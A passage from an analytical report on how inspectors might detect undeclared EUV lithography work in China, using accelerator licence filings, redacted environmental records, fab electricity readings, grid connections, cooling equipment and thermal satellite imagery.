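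Lithography accelerators could not easily stay under that limit. With 100 MeV electrons, the undulator formula gives 13.5 nm light only if the magnets repeat about every millimetre or less, compared with a centimetre in Tang and Deng's example. The published designs use beams of 400 MeV and upwards. (The rule does not affect laser-produced plasma sources.)

A March 2026 draft report from Sun Yat-sen University is a detailed example. The university plans to build a 200 MeV linear accelerator on its Shenzhen campus. The accelerator is a test machine for a future gamma-ray collider and has nothing to do with lithography. The site is a semi-underground car park, still in use at the time of the draft, between two science buildings and under a covered walkway. Converting about 951 square metres of it would change almost nothing that a satellite could see.

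The draft gives the street address and the part of the building. The total cost is 77.86 million yuan, including 12.8 million for shielding. The tunnel will be 51.7 metres long, 4.7 metres wide and up to 6.3 metres high, with concrete side walls a metre thick and a 60-centimetre roof. If all of that concrete is new, the university will need roughly 900 cubic metres, or a little over 110 lorry loads. A pipe will carry the tunnel's exhaust air to a rooftop outlet about 50 metres up, which may be the project's only outdoor trace apart from the lorries.

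The description of the beam is even more useful. The accelerator will deliver an average of 313 billion electrons a second, a current of 50 billionths of an ampere. At 200 million volts, the beam power is only 10 watts. KEK's proposed lithography accelerator would carry 200,000 times the current. An analyst with these figures could quickly rule out the Shenzhen machine as a high-power free-electron laser, but could not do so from the building alone.

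An injector that only tops up a storage ring would be harder to judge because its average current can also be tiny. But the ring would be a second Class I machine, and its own report would have to include a much larger circulating current.

The energy and current are harder to falsify than the stated purpose, because the shielding calculation depends on them. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which prepared the report for the university, used both figures to calculate how much radiation would get through the walls. A builder who understated them would either build walls too thin to protect the staff or have to explain why the walls were far too thick.

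The safety calculations put the expected dose rate at about 1.2 microsieverts an hour at three outdoor points close to the shielding while the beam is on. That is roughly ten times the natural radiation around the site, so a person there with a good handheld meter could probably tell when the machine was running. The plan is for 1,000 hours of beam a year. The reading would fall off with distance, and a builder could hide it with thicker walls.

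The university also lists the models and rooms of eight smaller radiation devices that it is already licensed to use. They include two transmission electron microscopes and a machine that cuts samples with an ion beam. Chip laboratories use similar instruments to inspect what they make. A scanner developer's radiation licence could therefore reveal an inspection laboratory even if the developer had no accelerator.

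However, the draft's description of the machine gives no figure for electricity use. It includes running hours, ventilation rates and the half cubic metre of cooling water in the tunnel, but an analyst could not work out from these how large a power connection the accelerator needs.

The records also show that the Ministry of Education approved the project's feasibility study in August 2023, more than two and a half years before the draft. But the land-use planning permit dates from 2018 and covers educational land, so an analyst who looked only at planning records would have found a university campus.

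Accelerator rings can also be completely hidden underground. In 2024 Guangdong's Department of Ecology and Environment approved a cancer treatment centre in Guangzhou with a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, in a four-level basement. The approval lists the site and the beam, carbon ions at up to 430 MeV per proton or neutron. An analyst who learned only that a Chinese city had a new underground ring might suspect a light source. The word "carbon" would rule out one for lithography, because ions that heavy give off far too little light.

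Smaller accelerators leave a shorter record. In December 2025 Peking University used the short form to file for an electron irradiation machine. A team testing components of a larger light source at low energy could probably use the same form, and its filing would look like many others from hospitals, factories and universities.

### Secrecy, deletions and missing records

All of this assumes that the builder has to file records and that the public can read them. The clearest exception is for projects involving state secrets, which China's 2023 energy rules excuse from a separate energy report, whatever their size. According to Anhui's Development and Reform Commission, the authority does not review these projects or issue opinions on them. Their planning documents must still analyse energy use, but outsiders have no right to see them. China's environmental impact law also excuses secret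 projects from public consultation, and military accelerators come under separate supervision.

A government that regarded an EUV programme as a national priority could use these exemptions for every site. No public list shows which projects have used them. The Guowang tender suggests that at least some work on lithography optics still goes through ordinary channels, perhaps because cleanroom contractors must hear about a job to bid on it. The EUV laboratory in Shenzhen that Reuters described is more likely to have used the exemptions, since nobody has publicly connected a filing with it. The absence of records is therefore very weak evidence that a state-backed site does not exist.

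Commercial secrecy affects many more filings. Companies can delete trade secrets from the public copy of an environmental form, and in Nanjing they do so with a standard declaration. Nanjing Tongmao Photonics, which makes optical fibre doped with rare earths, used it in 2025 to remove its raw materials, equipment and production process. Jiangsu Ruihua Optoelectronics, a maker of car display covers, gave the same reasons in nearly the same words in 2026. These details would identify a lithography plant, but makers of ordinary products delete them too, so a deletion is not evidence of anything unusual. Kuafu Electronic Materials (2024), a supplier to chipmakers in Guangdong, removed similar details but offered readers a paper copy on request. A foreign analyst who asked for one would reveal their interest to the company.

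Redactions are often uneven. A 2026 form for a national sensor innovation centre in Nanjing replaces the cost and project code with asterisks, but still gives the coordinates, the 14,300 square metres of rented floor space, the eight-month construction time and the presence of chlorine in the exhaust.

The Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing called its project an "integration sub-platform" of a platform for designing and testing micro- and nanosystems, which could describe many kinds of facility. In its completion report of November 2025, the spaces for the address, product, capacity and cost appear to be blank. But the report names the builder and shows that the environmental office of Huairou district approved the project. Construction began on 5 November 2024 and trial operation on 2 June 2025, so an analyst could search images of Huairou for a building that changed between those dates.

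Records can also become inaccessible from abroad while remaining online in China. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested 13,508 Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall*, apparently describing the same study, reported that more than half were inaccessible from abroad. Brussee argues that local officials are responding to pressure from above over cybersecurity, including fears that foreigners are collecting open data. Each office decides for itself, so the blocking is uneven. An analyst with a connection inside China can get around it but can't recover a file that an office has deleted. Consultation drafts may be online for only a few weeks, so analysts have to save copies as they appear.

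Some builders file late. In a 2026 form, the optics maker Wuxi North Huguang admits that it built its extension before getting approval. The project's code appears to date from April 2023, about three years earlier. The owner of a circuit-board factory in Chongqing opened it in 2022 with no environmental filing, according to the later form *年产500万套PCBA电路板项目*, and officials served a penalty notice. Neither case suggests that the company was hiding sensitive work. But if ordinary companies can operate for years before the paperwork appears, a missing filing cannot show that a building is empty.

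Splitting one site among several companies is harder to document. Three companies could each report 4.9 GWh a year, just below the energy threshold, and together run an average load of almost 1.7 MW. Related companies do occupy neighbouring buildings under different names, as at the Guanlan plants and the paired fabs that Patel and colleagues described. But these examples do not show that anyone divided a project to avoid a review, and the arrangement has ordinary commercial reasons.

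Coordinates can help link filings signed by different companies. The Wuxi, Yitang and Nanjing forms all give them, so an analyst can map every filing in a district and group those on the same block. An optics workshop, a laser laboratory and a "precision environment" project within 200 metres of each other would deserve a closer look, even if each seemed ordinary by itself.

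## How one scanner's load disappears in a fab's electricity use

Any scanner that adds to chip output has to run in a fab, where its electricity use mixes with that of hundreds of other machines. Suppose an inspector has daily electricity readings for a whole fab and wants to know whether an undeclared EUV scanner has started up. A few weeks of readings would probably show a rise as large as one scanner's load. Linking the rise to a scanner is much harder, because fabs keep adding machines, changing output and adjusting cooling.

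### What one scanner draws

TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* estimates that each EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 GWh a year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst firm raises alarm about EUV chipmaking tools* gives the power draw as up to 1,170 kW for a current scanner and 1,400 kW for a High-NA one. A current scanner would use 10.2 GWh only if it drew 1,170 kW all year. Scanners stop for maintenance and wait for wafers, so they use somewhat less.

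ASML's figures of 1.26 MW and 1.37 MW include cooling. TechInsights does not say whether its figures do. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), the engineer Ton van der Net recalls that a team began looking at the power and cooling that EUV machines need about seven years earlier. The team estimated a total of around 1.3 MW per system, much of it for cooling and handling hydrogen.

ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* puts the NXE:3800E at 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass in 2025, down from 5.9 the year before. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the machine's speed as 195 wafers an hour, upgradable to 230. At 5.5 kilowatt-hours each, 230 wafers an hour comes to 1,265 kW, almost exactly ASML's figure of 1.26 MW for the whole machine, while 195 comes to 1,073 kW. ASML's figure therefore probably describes an upgraded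 scanner at full speed, and a slower one might draw a little over 1 MW.

| Machine | Load | Electricity per year if it never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Current EUV scanner, TechInsights | 1.17 MW | 10.2 GWh |
| Current EUV scanner, ASML | 1.26 MW | 11.0 GWh |
| High-NA EUV scanner, TechInsights | 1.40 MW | 12.2 GWh |
| High-NA EUV scanner, ASML | 1.37 MW | 12.0 GWh |
| Immersion DUV scanner, ASML | 0.15–0.17 MW | 1.3–1.5 GWh |

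The calculations below use 1.17 MW for an EUV scanner and 0.16 MW for an immersion machine. A home-built EUV scanner could draw much more or less power than ASML's, since an inefficient laser would raise its load and a weaker light source would lower it.

### What a fab draws

TechInsights expects leading-edge fabs to use more than 54,000 GWh of electricity a year by 2030. Tom's Hardware puts the number of fabs with EUV scanners at 59 by then, up from 31 when TechInsights made the forecast. That is about 915 GWh a year per fab, or an average load of 104 MW. One scanner, using 10.2 GWh a year, would account for 1.1% of a fab's load. All the EUV scanners together would use 6,100 GWh a year, about 11% of the total, which implies roughly 600 scanners, or ten per fab.

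Press reports often misprint the units. Tom's Hardware writes "915 GW/year" for the average fab. Read as 915 gigawatts, that would be over twenty times Shanghai's peak demand in 2025. Maruccia, in *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption*, gives the 54,000 figure in gigawatt-hours in one paragraph and in gigawatts in another. Taipei Times (2025) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner saying that TSMC used up to "205 kilowatt-hours" at its Taiwanese fabs in 2023, which would run one EUV scanner for about ten minutes. The costs in the same article imply about 20.4 billion kilowatt-hours. Chinese has a unit for a hundred million, which somebody probably dropped in translation.

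Company reports also contain such errors, and one is as large as a scanner's power draw. SMIC's *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* lists a saving of 11.91 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.36 MW, from replacing two old ice machines. But the same report puts the combined saving from all of the year's projects at 7.94 million kilowatt-hours. The carbon savings listed beside the ice machines imply 1.19 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.14 MW. An analyst who trusted the printed figure would think SMIC had freed enough power to run an EUV scanner, when it had freed less than an immersion scanner needs.

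Figures for real fabs are close to the TechInsights average. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) estimates that each of three fabs at TSMC's Phoenix site will use 2.85 GWh a day at full production. The estimate is based on observations at TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, whose design the company is copying as closely as it can.

| Site or company | Average load | Share of one EUV scanner |
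|---|---|---|
| Average fab with EUV in 2030, from TechInsights' forecast | 104 MW | 1.1% |
| TSMC Arizona, one fab at full production | 119 MW | 1.0% |
| TSMC Arizona, three fabs at full production | 356 MW | 0.3% |
| SMIC, whole company, 2024 | 463 MW | 0.25% |
| TSMC, whole company, 2025 | 3,280 MW | 0.04% |

The bottom row comes from TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, which gives total energy use of 30,990 GWh, 92.8% of it purchased electricity. Companies publish annual totals like this, but one more scanner would raise TSMC's total by about one part in 2,800.

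Planned capacity and average use are also easy to confuse. According to Arizona Technology Council's *Utility company makes progress*, the local utility expects the first phase in Phoenix to need about 200 MW. NIST's daily figure implies an average of 119 MW. The 200 MW is probably the capacity the utility must keep ready for peaks and later growth. An analyst who compared it with metered consumption might conclude that 81 MW of equipment was missing.

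TrendForce's *TSMC’s EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025) reports that production machines use 46.1% of TSMC's electricity and supporting systems, such as cooling and air handling, use 53.9%. At those shares, a 104 MW fab would use 48 MW for production machines and 56 MW for support. A change of about 2% in the support load would be as large as an EUV scanner's whole load.

### Finding a one per cent step

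The fab's load varies from day to day even if nobody installs anything. We assume this variation is random and independent from one day to the next, with a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1%, or 1.04 MW. The 1% is only an assumption because chipmakers publish annual totals and NIST gives a single daily figure for full production.

On any one day, an EUV scanner's 1.17 MW would hardly stand out. Averaging helps, because random rises and falls partly cancel. The average of n days varies by the daily figure divided by the square root of n, and the difference between two such averages varies by √2 times as much. For 14 days before and 14 days after a suspected start, that is 1.04 × √(2/14), or 0.39 MW. Three times this is 1.18 MW, almost exactly the scanner's load. In general:

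days needed on each side = 2 × (3 × daily variation ÷ size of the step)²

The factor of 3 is the usual threshold of three standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about once in 740 comparisons. A false alarm is unlikely when inspectors check one fab around one suspected date. But an inspectorate that watched 59 fabs and compared consecutive fortnights in non-overlapping pairs would make about 770 comparisons a year, and should expect about one false alarm a year even if no fab changed anything.

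Fourteen days is also too short for reliable detection. If the scanner's load equals the threshold, random variation will push the measured step below the threshold about half the time. To catch nine scanners in ten, the inspectorate would need about 29 days on each side.

The result depends strongly on the assumed variation. At 0.5% a day, four days on each side would be enough, and at 2% it would take 57. At the 1% level, detecting an early home-built scanner that drew only 0.5 MW would take 78 days on each side. Detecting an immersion scanner would take about 760 days before its arrival and 760 after, more than two years each.

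The weakest assumption may be that daily deviations are independent. Hot weather and busy production both last for weeks, so a high day tends to follow another high day. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous day's, the period needed grows from 14 days to about 80. In that time, the season changes and the fab will almost certainly have installed other equipment.

### Other causes of the same change

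SMIC's accounts show that its electricity use rose from 3,194 GWh in 2023 to 4,065 GWh in 2024, an increase of about 98 MW in average load. That equals the load of more than 80 EUV scanners, but SMIC added it without EUV, as ASML has delivered no EUV scanners to China. The growth was spread across fabs in several cities, but it averaged nearly 2 MW a week company-wide.

TrendForce reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose in 2025 by about 111,000 wafers, counted as 8-inch equivalents, to 1.059 million. If load grew in proportion, that would add roughly 54 MW to the 2024 figure. An inspector with daily readings would find many real increases of about a megawatt and would have to work out which machines caused them.

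A fab's electricity use can also rise when its existing machines get busier. SMIC used 93.5% of its capacity in 2025, up 8 percentage points from the year before, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year*. If half of a 104 MW fab's load follows its output and the rest stays fixed, the same increase would add about 5 MW, as much as four EUV scanners.

The inspector could not fully correct for this by dividing the load by the number of wafers produced, because energy use per wafer also changes, particularly on new production lines. TSMC reports that its 3-nanometre process was 50% more energy-efficient in its second year of volume production than in its first, so it used a third less electricity for the same output. An extra scanner would have a small effect on the fab's electricity use compared with that change.

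Cooling also makes a fab's load drift with the seasons. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026) gives the city's peak load as 42.16 gigawatts in summer and 33.23 gigawatts in winter. A fab should vary much less than a city full of home air conditioners, because its machines run all year. But even if a 104 MW fab's load rose by only 5% between April and August, it would rise by about 0.6 MW each fortnight, which is half a scanner's load. The inspector could subtract a typical response to temperature and humidity, but any error in the correction would look like a small change in equipment.

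Energy-saving work can hide a new machine's load by cutting load elsewhere. SMIC upgraded two cooling towers in 2024, saving 1.53 GWh a year. That averages 0.17 MW, about as much as an immersion scanner draws. TSMC saved 85 GWh, an average of nearly 10 MW, by putting backup exhaust-treatment units into sleep mode. In 2025 it carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures, which together save about 900 GWh a year. If a fab completed some of this work in the same month that a scanner started, its total electricity use might not rise.

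The scanner's load may not rise sharply either, because engineers test and adjust the machine for weeks or months before it runs full time. If the load rose evenly over 90 days, it would add only about 0.18 MW to the difference in average power between two neighbouring fortnights.

### When an EUV scanner replaces other machines

If an EUV scanner takes over layers that a fab used to print with several DUV exposures, some DUV scanners become free or idle, and the net change in load is smaller than 1.2 MW.

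ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists one immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour. At 0.16 MW, it uses about 0.54 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass, a tenth of the EUV figure. If one EUV exposure replaced three immersion exposures, an EUV scanner handling 230 wafers an hour would do the work of 2.3 immersion scanners, which together draw about 0.37 MW. The switch would increase the scanners' total draw by about 0.9 MW.

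Other machines affect a fab's electricity use more than the scanner does. Each extra DUV exposure usually requires its own coating, etching and cleaning, and TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment ‘Budgets’ of Chipmaking* (2025) lists avoiding such steps among EUV's advantages. In the example, the EUV scanner uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer and the three DUV exposures use 1.6, a difference of 3.9. But the EUV route also avoids two rounds of coating, etching and cleaning. If each round uses at least 2 kilowatt-hours, avoiding them offsets the EUV scanner's extra electricity use.

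Each round probably needs more than that. Between 2021 and 2025, TSMC used an average of about 26 to 41 kilowatt-hours of energy per mask layer on each 12-inch wafer. That average includes the building and all the supporting systems, much of which would keep running with fewer layers. But TSMC's share for production machines is 46.1%, which is about 12 kilowatt-hours even at the lowest value. A switch to EUV could therefore lower the electricity needed for each finished wafer, and an inspector who waited for a rise could miss the switch.

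How the fab's total load changes depends on what the owner does with the freed machines. The total might stay roughly level or rise if the machines are used to make more wafers, or fall if they stand idle. A fab that was only testing a home-built EUV scanner would probably keep its whole DUV process running beside it, so most of the new load would show in the total at first, and some of it could disappear later.

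Energy per wafer is a poor way to count scanners. DIGITIMES reports that ASML's main strategy for saving energy is to raise its machines' throughput and simplify the production steps, so a scanner can use less energy per wafer while drawing as much power as before.

### Meters closer to the machine

A meter on one supply line inside the fab avoids much of the random variation. The table applies the same formula to smaller groups of machines and keeps the 1% assumption.

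| What the meter covers | Normal load | Days on each side for an EUV scanner | Days on each side for an immersion scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fab | 104 MW | 14 | about 760 |
| One large supply line | 20 MW | 1 | 28 |
| One group of machines | 5 MW | 1 | 2 |

The power draw of a small group of machines probably varies by more than 1%, since there are fewer machines to average out each other's fluctuations. Even if it varied by 5%, an EUV scanner on a 5 MW line would be detectable within a day, but an immersion scanner would take more than six weeks to detect.

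Meters closer to the machines also make it easier to find the cause of a change in load. On a line that serves only twenty machines, an inspector could ask the fab for a list of them and compare it with the readings. New pumps in another building would no longer affect those readings. But the fab's owner normally controls such meters, so asking for access to them is a much larger demand than asking a grid company for the reading at the site's main connection.

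An EUV scanner would draw power through several cables. The laser and the hydrogen equipment may have their own, and part of the cooling load falls on central chillers that serve the whole fab. An inspector who looked for 1.26 MW on a single circuit could miss a scanner whose parts drew 450, 300 and 250 kW on three separate circuits. Adding the chillers' full consumption to ASML's figure would overstate the load, because that figure already includes cooling.

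If a circuit began drawing several hundred kilowatts, that could rule out a single immersion scanner as the source, but the circuit could still be feeding a bank of heaters or vacuum pumps. The size of the load also wouldn't show who built the machine. In China, any confirmed EUV load would deserve an explanation. At a fab with ten declared ASML scanners, the inspector would have to match each circuit to a machine and look for an eleventh scanner.

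### The rhythm of the laser

Changes in a machine's load over time are more informative than its average load. Engineers have long tried to identify household appliances from the size and timing of the sudden changes they cause in the main meter's readings, a technique called non-intrusive load monitoring. Switching off an EUV scanner's laser causes a fairly large change, cutting the load by about 400 kW at once.

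In a 104 MW fab, however, 400 kW is only 0.4% of the total, so a single jump would be lost among pumps and heaters switching on and off. If an inspector knew when the laser paused, averaging the load over a hundred pauses would reduce the random variation tenfold and might reveal the pattern. But those times are in the fab's production records, and an inspector who could check those would have little need for the electricity data.

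Most meter data is also too coarse to isolate one scanner's load. TSMC matches its fabs' demand with renewable supply in 15-minute intervals. A two-minute laser pause would lower a 15-minute average by only 53 kW. At 230 wafers an hour, each interval covers more than 57 wafers, so the pattern of single exposures disappears.

Readings every second could be far more useful on the laser's own circuit. A scanner at that speed finishes a wafer about every 16 seconds, and its laser does not need to fire while the machine changes wafers. Unless the power supply smooths out these changes, the load should rise and fall with that period for hours, which few other large loads in a fab are likely to do. This pattern would probably be the strongest electrical evidence of a working scanner, but detecting it requires a fast meter on the laser's circuit.

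The pattern would need testing against other designs. A slower home-built scanner would have a longer period, and a more efficient laser would cause smaller jumps. A storage ring would draw nearly constant power whether or not its scanners were printing wafers, so the search could miss an accelerator source.

### TSMC's changes to the pattern

TSMC is already changing the pattern to save energy, through an "EUV Dynamic Energy Saving Program" it began with its equipment suppliers in 2024. TSMC (2025) reports that the programme cut a scanner's instantaneous power consumption by 44% and should save about 8% of its electricity over a year. TSMC began installing it at three fabs in September 2025 and planned to have it on all its EUV machines by the end of that year. New fabs will have it as standard.

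A 44% cut in power would save 8% over a year if the low-power mode ran 18% of the time, or a little over four hours a day. TSMC says it links the controls to the fab's automation system and production needs. TrendForce cites a suggestion from Tom's Hardware that a scanner might switch to low power when no wafers are waiting. For a machine that draws 1.17 MW, the cut would be about 515 kW, somewhat more than ASML measured from switching off the laser alone. The extra saving could come from cooling or hydrogen handling.

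The programme makes a scanner harder to detect in a fab's total electricity use. Each machine's average load falls by about 94 kW, so installing the controls on twelve or thirteen scanners would save as much power as one new scanner uses. A fab could do both in the same month with no net change in its electricity use.

That example assumes the full 8% saving, but TSMC's other figures suggest a smaller effect. Its 2025 report describes the savings as "up to" 8%, and the company expects to save a total of 190 GWh by 2030. If each scanner saved 8% of 10.2 GWh a year, fewer than 50 scanners would reach that total in about five years. TSMC probably has well over 100, so the typical saving may be less than half the pilot result. In that case, more scanners would need the controls to offset one new machine.

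The programme might make the scanner easier to recognise on a single circuit, because it adds drops of roughly half a megawatt that follow the arrival of wafers. But an inspector who learned the pattern from data collected before 2025 would look for the wrong one, and another software update could change it again. TSMC is also considering similar controls for its DUV scanners and other machines, whose loads would then rise and fall with production too.

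An owner who wanted to hide a scanner could use the same kind of controls in reverse. An electric heater that switched on whenever the scanner went into low-power mode would keep the circuit's load almost flat. It would remove the slow jumps, but smoothing the 16-second rhythm would need a faster device. The heater would use about 0.8 GWh a year, which costs less than $100,000 at the electricity price in TrendForce's article, compared with roughly $180 million for an NXE:3800E, according to Tom's Hardware.

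### Many scanners at once

Ten EUV scanners starting together would add 11.7 MW, which an inspector could notice in a single day's reading. But a fab that installs ten scanners for new production also installs the line's other machines, which would add about 92 MW if EUV accounts for 11% of the load, as TechInsights estimates. An inspector could tell from the readings that there was a large new fab, which would be visible in satellite images anyway, but not whether it had nine, ten or eleven scanners, since each would be about 1% of the total.

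The scanners would be easier to detect at an existing fab that had stopped expanding. If its load rose by 12 MW in a few weeks with no new building and no announced increase in capacity, the owner would have fewer innocent explanations. The rise could be smaller if the scanners replaced DUV steps, and the owner could also install them one at a time. Each scanner would then add about as much load as SMIC's fabs together added every four or five days in 2024.

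## Power connections and waste heat at a separate development site

A scanner adds about 1% to the electricity use of the fab around it. At a development centre with no fab next door, switching on a 1 MW test stand could raise the whole site's load by half or more, and anyone with the meter readings would notice on the first day. Outsiders rarely have those readings, so they must estimate the load from the site's power supply and cooling equipment.

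### What such a site would draw

Suppose a company has three EUV source test stands, one prototype scanner, 2,000 square metres of cleanroom and offices for 500 people. Each stand draws 1 MW for six hours a day, and the prototype draws 1.2 MW, including cooling, half the time. The cleanroom and office figures are rough assumptions.

| Part of the site | Peak load | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| Three source test stands | 3.0 MW | 0.75 MW |
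| Prototype scanner | 1.2 MW | 0.6 MW |
| Cleanrooms | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Offices and workshops | 0.3 MW | 0.15 MW |
| Total | 4.9 MW | 1.9 MW |

The site would use about 17 GWh a year. If its manager ran only one stand at a time, the peak would fall to 2.9 MW and the engineers would still get all their hours. (An accelerator source could need anything from 0.5 to 10 MW.)

The next table compares this site with ordinary neighbours. The data centre's peak comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which estimates that 5,000 AI chips need about 6 MW. The other neighbours' figures are plausible guesses.

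| Site | Peak | Average | Daily pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development centre | 4.9 MW | 1.9 MW | Steps of about 1 MW at irregular hours |
| Office campus of 50,000 m² | 2.5 MW | 0.6 MW | High on working days, low at night |
| Small data centre | 6 MW | 5 MW | Nearly flat |
| Car-parts plant with furnaces | 6 MW | 3 MW | Follows the shifts, with steps when a furnace starts |
| University with an accelerator | 12 MW | 6 MW | Busy by day, higher for weeks when the accelerator runs |

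The development centre's electrical load is not large enough to stand out. Scher and Thiergart write that 6 MW, about what 5,500 American homes use, is too small a load to help reveal a secret data centre. By the same measure, the development centre's average load equals that of about 1,700 homes.

The site's daily power pattern is more unusual. A data centre with a similar peak load would draw almost constant power, and an office campus would use much less at night. But a car-parts plant with a 1 MW induction furnace, or a workshop that tests large motors, could produce load steps of the same size.

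### Lines, transformers and generators

The voltage of a supply line gives a rough idea of how much it can carry. For the three-phase supply that factories use:

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The development centre's 4.9 MW peak needs about 300 amperes at 10 kilovolts, which one underground cable can carry. This assumes a typical power factor (the share of the current that does useful work) of about 0.95. The same current would deliver 17 MW at 35 kilovolts and 54 MW at 110 kilovolts. A new 110-kilovolt substation for a single customer therefore suggests a load of tens of megawatts, far more than this site needs.

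The grid operator TenneT will extend a high-voltage station near Best for ASML's new campus near Eindhoven, according to IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus*. The development centre would need only a few transformers that step 10 kilovolts down to 400 volts. Each is about the size of a small van and usually stands in a ground-floor room or a metal cabinet.

Analysts can sometimes estimate a substation's capacity by comparing it with one they know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* did this for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The local utility had marked two substations on a satellite picture, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A third substation was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it would add another 150 MW, which broadly matched the utility's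 figures.

The 8 MW substation would be big enough for the development centre, but it was there before xAI arrived, and an analyst could not have told from its appearance who was using it. The comparison also requires a view of the equipment, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that substations in China are often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing.

A builder could avoid a new grid connection by generating power on site, but the generators would be easy to spot. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colossus had 35 gas turbines outdoors by April 2025, although its permits covered only 15. Photographs taken from an aircraft revealed the extra turbines.

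An analyst who estimated this site's load from the capacity of its backup generators would underestimate it several times over. Data centres often have enough generators to carry their full peak load, housed in rows of long boxes beside the building. But a light source can stop in a power cut, so the development centre would need backup mainly for exhaust fans, controls and some of the cleanroom. One diesel generator in a shipping container could supply that.

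Transformer capacity would instead overstate the site's average power use. To keep working when a transformer fails, the owner might install two groups that can each carry the full 4.9 MW, giving nearly 10 MW of capacity for an average load of 1.9 MW. The total may be higher still because builders allow for growth and transformers come in standard sizes. In China, large customers pay a monthly charge based on transformer capacity or peak demand, which gives them a reason to limit the excess.

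Peak power capacity also exceeds consumption inside a scanner. After a visit to ASML in 2017, KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, reported that the power supply for the moving stages could deliver a peak of 150 kW. The system consumes much less than that because it stores and reuses the energy of motion.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI has built a model that estimates a site's cooling capacity from the number and diameter of its outdoor fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

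That is about 15 MW per fan. At the same ratio of heat to fan area, the development centre's full 4.9 MW peak would need one fan about 3.1 metres across, and the owner might install a second as a spare. Both would be clear in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, but a hotel or shopping centre could have the same equipment.

Epoch AI says that 80% of its estimates of a data centre's computing load fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same error applied here, an estimate of 4.9 MW could correspond to a true load of 3.5 to 6.9 MW. Subtracting the power used by the prototype, cleanrooms and offices would leave enough for as few as one or two test stands or as many as five.

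Mistaking one type of cooler for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A development centre using a few megawatts could put similar cooling equipment behind wall louvres.

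Even a correct count gives only the maximum heat that the plant can remove. Moving fans and cars parked at the doors can show that a building is running, as in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, but a picture does not reliably show how fast the fans are turning. A site with half of its fans moving may therefore be using much less than half of its cooling capacity.

### What a thermal satellite records

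All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, a square metre of roof radiates about 450 watts, and each extra degree adds about 6 watts. A thermal satellite measures this radiation, and analysts convert it into a surface temperature. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) stresses that surface temperature is different from air temperature.

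Waste heat mostly leaves in air and water vapour. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (Arizona State University, 2026) reports that air-cooled condensers at data centres blow out air 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings. To remove 1 MW in air that is 10°C warmer, fans have to move about 83 cubic metres a second, which fits through a 12-square-metre opening at 7 metres a second. Air is almost transparent at the wavelengths that thermal satellites use, so they record mainly the warm metal of the fans and coils and very little of the rising plume.

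Evaporation hides the heat even better. A cooling tower needs about 1.5 tonnes of water an hour to remove 1 MW by evaporation alone. On a hot, dry afternoon, the damp air leaving the tower can be cooler than the air around it, so the tower might look like a cold spot. In winter, the same tower can produce a white cloud visible in ordinary satellite images.

The roof also reveals little, although a satellite could measure its warming. If 1 MW spread evenly over a square 100 metres on each side and left through the surface, the heat flow would be 100 watts per square metre. A roof in a light wind loses about 20 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than the air, so it would warm by about 5°C.

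The cooling system carries the heat away before it reaches the roof and keeps the rooms at about 22°C whether or not the test stands are running. With good insulation and outside air at 12°C, about 3 watts per square metre would leak through the roof and warm it by 0.15°C, the same as for an empty building heated to the same temperature.

Sunlight has a much greater effect. At midday it can deliver about 1,000 watts per square metre, of which a dark roof might absorb 900 and a pale one 300. Painting a dark roof a pale colour would therefore change the heat at its surface by as much as 6 MW of machinery would, even if all the machinery's heat escaped through the roof. Night images avoid direct sunlight, but concrete stays warm for hours after sunset. Bare metal gives off infrared poorly and can look colder than it is.

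Finer thermal resolution helps more than anything else. *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating city temperatures, gives Landsat's thermal resolution as 100 metres, with an image every 16 days. Two of these American satellites are now operating, which shortens the interval to 8 days when the sky is clear. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when roofs are already warming. NASA designed ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, to have pixels of about 70 metres, and it passes at varying hours of the day and night.

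HotSat-2, a commercial satellite from the British company SatVu, has 3.5-metre pixels. The table shows how much the 12-square-metre outlet, at 10°C above its surroundings, would raise the average temperature of one pixel.

| Instrument | Pixel width | Rise in the pixel's average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.01°C |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | 0.02°C |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | up to 10°C |

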